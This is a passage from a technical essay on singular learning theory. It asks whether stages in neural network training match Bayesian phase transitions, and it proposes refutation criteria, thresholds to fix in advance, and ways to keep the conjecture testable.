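| Two structures form in opposite orders in n and in steps, beyond seed noise | Order, sequence, timing | Trained networks do not match the posterior; memorization stops a structure from forming; the onset threshold is unsuitable |
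| A structure's onset depends on steps but not on n | Timing, if sample size means distinct examples | The critical size is below the smallest subset; repeated passes act like extra data |
| No order-preserving alignment matches the subset-trained networks to checkpoints better than the controls do | Sequence, timing | Subset-trained networks end in the wrong phase; the coordinates miss the relevant structure |
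| An intervention swaps two predicted critical sizes, but the stages keep their order | Order, sequence, timing | The values of λ are wrong; the intervention also changed the constants or the available phases |

Only the result in the first row would count against the antecedent claim. The stages in small transformers where the LLC falls may already be examples of that result, depending on the explanation for them.

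The strongest version of the result in the third row would be a structure that forms on a dataset well below the critical size for that structure. The autoencoder's step to 5+ may be such a case. This result would rule out using the number of distinct examples as the equivalent sample size, but not a conversion that also counts repeated passes.

Some order-preserving alignment always exists, so the fourth row concerns how well the best one performs.

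#### Results that leave the antecedent claim standing

A posterior transition that never occurs during training, such as the autoencoder's step from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, counts against the sequence claim but not the antecedent claim.

Lavie and colleagues explain how such a gap can arise. A noisy sampler that runs for unlimited time before its noise is reduced towards zero ends in the phase with the highest posterior probability, but training with no noise from the start can stay in a local minimum forever.

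The antecedent claim can also hold if different seeds make the same transition at different times, or if two transitions occur in the wrong order. Proof that gradient descent does not sample from the posterior would not refute any of the four claims, because they concern which phases occur and when. A process can pass through phases in the predicted order without visiting each one with the predicted probability.

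### Thresholds to fix in advance

Each row of the table needs a threshold that separates a refutation from an inconclusive result. The values below are proposals for a first experiment. Other values might be better, but the researchers should publish their choices before they see the data.

- For a fall in λ, the estimate should decrease by more than three standard errors in at least four of five seeds, and at every sampler temperature on a list chosen in advance. The researchers should also state the smallest n they consider and the largest difference in constants they will accept.
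- For a reversal, one structure should come first in at least nine of ten training runs, and the other should come first in at least nine of ten series of nested subsets. If all orders were random, ten structures would produce such a reversed pair only about 1% of the time (author's arithmetic, treating the 45 pairs separately).
- For an onset that does not depend on n, the onset step should vary by no more than the spread between seeds across a sixteenfold range of n. The smallest subset should be at most a quarter of the predicted critical size, and only runs that repeat their data should count.
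- For a failed alignment, the error in predicting held-out onsets should be at least as large as under smooth drift, or more than half of the matched pairs should be over twice as far apart as two seeds.
- For an intervention, the predicted critical sizes should differ by at least a factor of four both before and after the swap, and the stages should keep their original order in at least nine of ten seeds.

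The order of the stages also depends on the training procedure. Someone could freeze the attention heads that would form an induction circuit and unfreeze them only after every other structure has developed. This would change the order without changing the loss function or the posterior. No predicted order can therefore hold for every training procedure, so the researchers should limit the claim to ordinary training and specify the optimizer, initialization and learning rates.

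The test also needs a success criterion. The intervention might have to swap the stages in at least nine of ten seeds, in a case where the separate training times predict no swap. Results between the two thresholds would count as undecided.

### When a rescue makes the claim untestable

Each prediction depends on the correspondence, an estimate of λ, a definition of each phase and an assumption about the constants, so a failed prediction could mean that any of them is wrong. Blaming the estimate, the definition or the assumption is legitimate if someone can check it independently.

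The constants are the easiest to misuse. For any transition and any n, the value

Δc = −n · ΔL − Δλ · log n

makes n the critical sample size. With a free constant for each phase, a proponent could therefore give all the transitions critical sizes in whatever order training happened to follow.

The same formula can be used to test a defence of the order claim that relies on a difference in constants, because it gives the range in which that difference must fall. In the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, stage LM3 has a falling LLC and lies between stages with calculated critical sizes of 81 and 99. For its own critical size to fall between these, LM3 would need a Δc between about 21.5 and 25.0, if the constants stay equal for the other two stages (author's arithmetic). These values are only an illustration, because they depend heavily on the sampler's settings. Anyone who uses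 this defence should calculate the required range, measure the constants and accept the result.

Redefining the phases after seeing the results is harder to detect. For example, merging LM3 with LM4 removes the fall in λ but puts the critical sizes in the wrong order. A researcher free to choose either definition would merge the stages when testing the antecedent claim and separate them when testing the order claim. The same definition should apply to every claim, and it should be based on the network's outputs or loss, so that identifying a transition does not depend on whether λ falls.

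Doubts about the estimator must apply to rises in λ̂ as well as falls. If changing the temperature can reverse the sign of Δλ, the experiment has not tested the antecedent claim.

The correction for the "almost equal" dataset is an example of a reasonable one. The intended change in λ did not happen, but Wang and Murfet could measure the change that did, and its direction matched the results from the retrained networks. If they had instead assumed that the LLCs changed in the right way, the retraining could not have tested the explanation.

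The antecedent claim becomes untestable in practice if its defenders set no limit on the constants, allow phases to be redefined for each transition, and accept estimates only when they show λ rising. The same choices make the order claim untestable, and the timing claim becomes untestable if each run can have its own conversion function.

### Positions on the conjecture

The strongest position holds that most of the sudden changes seen in training are Bayesian phase transitions. Its proponents argue that the loss landscape causes transitions both in training and in the Bayesian posterior. For large enough n, they say, the only serious doubt about whether a change in training has a Bayesian counterpart is whether λ is higher in the later phase, which researchers can estimate. They accept that one training run resembles a single particle, which has no phase transitions in physics, and that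 a network may learn some things gradually.

This position has the merit of being refutable. A replicated fall in λ with well-measured constants would count against it, and a number of such cases would refute the word "most" in its claim. The many reported rises in λ̂ support it less than they seem to, because a fall in the checkpoint's own loss can by itself raise the estimate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes the LLC evidence as largely retrospective, because researchers matched changes in the estimate to developments they already knew about. Correctly predicting a stage in advance would be more convincing.

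A more modest view treats the posterior as an idealized model of training. Lee and colleagues used it this way to predict changes in the influence between examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* explicitly aims to validate the posterior as a partial model of reinforcement learning. Wang and Murfet similarly describe the link between the posterior and gradient descent as a hypothesis, not a theorem, and present their successful interventions as further evidence for it.

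An idealization can be useful even if some of its predictions fail, as frictionless motion is in physics. On this view, two stages occurring in reverse order would show a limit of the model but need not end its use. The danger is that users will define the model's purpose by whichever predictions succeed. They can avoid this by listing in advance the kinds of prediction they expect to hold and comparing these with the predictions of simpler models. If frequency and separate training times predict the order of stages as well as critical sample sizes do, the posterior adds nothing to predicting that order, though it might still help researchers choose training data or locate circuits.

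Some critics object that a theory of Bayesian learning isn't automatically a theory of gradient descent, even if both use the same loss. Exact Bayesian inference is intractable for large networks, so we can't assume that any practical optimizer follows it. These critics would like a version of singular learning theory for a tractable algorithm, perhaps with a geometric quantity that controls how long the algorithm takes to move between phases. Wang and Zhu's formula for waiting times, which contains both λ and the barrier height, is a step in this direction for one idealized process.

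Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think real training probably does not sample from the posterior. Langevin-type noisy gradient descent would do so in principle, but it would take unrealistically long to spread over the space of weights. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has the additional problem that it does not visit weights within a low-loss region in the proportions the posterior requires.

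They still accept that volume matters, and find it reasonable that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of its basin, meaning all the starting weights from which training leads to that region. They also estimated how much of the space of weights behaves like a given network, and found that this volume shrinks as language models train, which agrees with the general picture of growing complexity.

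Basin sizes concern where training ends and do not give critical sample sizes. Scherlis and Belrose could therefore be right about which solutions training finds even if the order claim is false.
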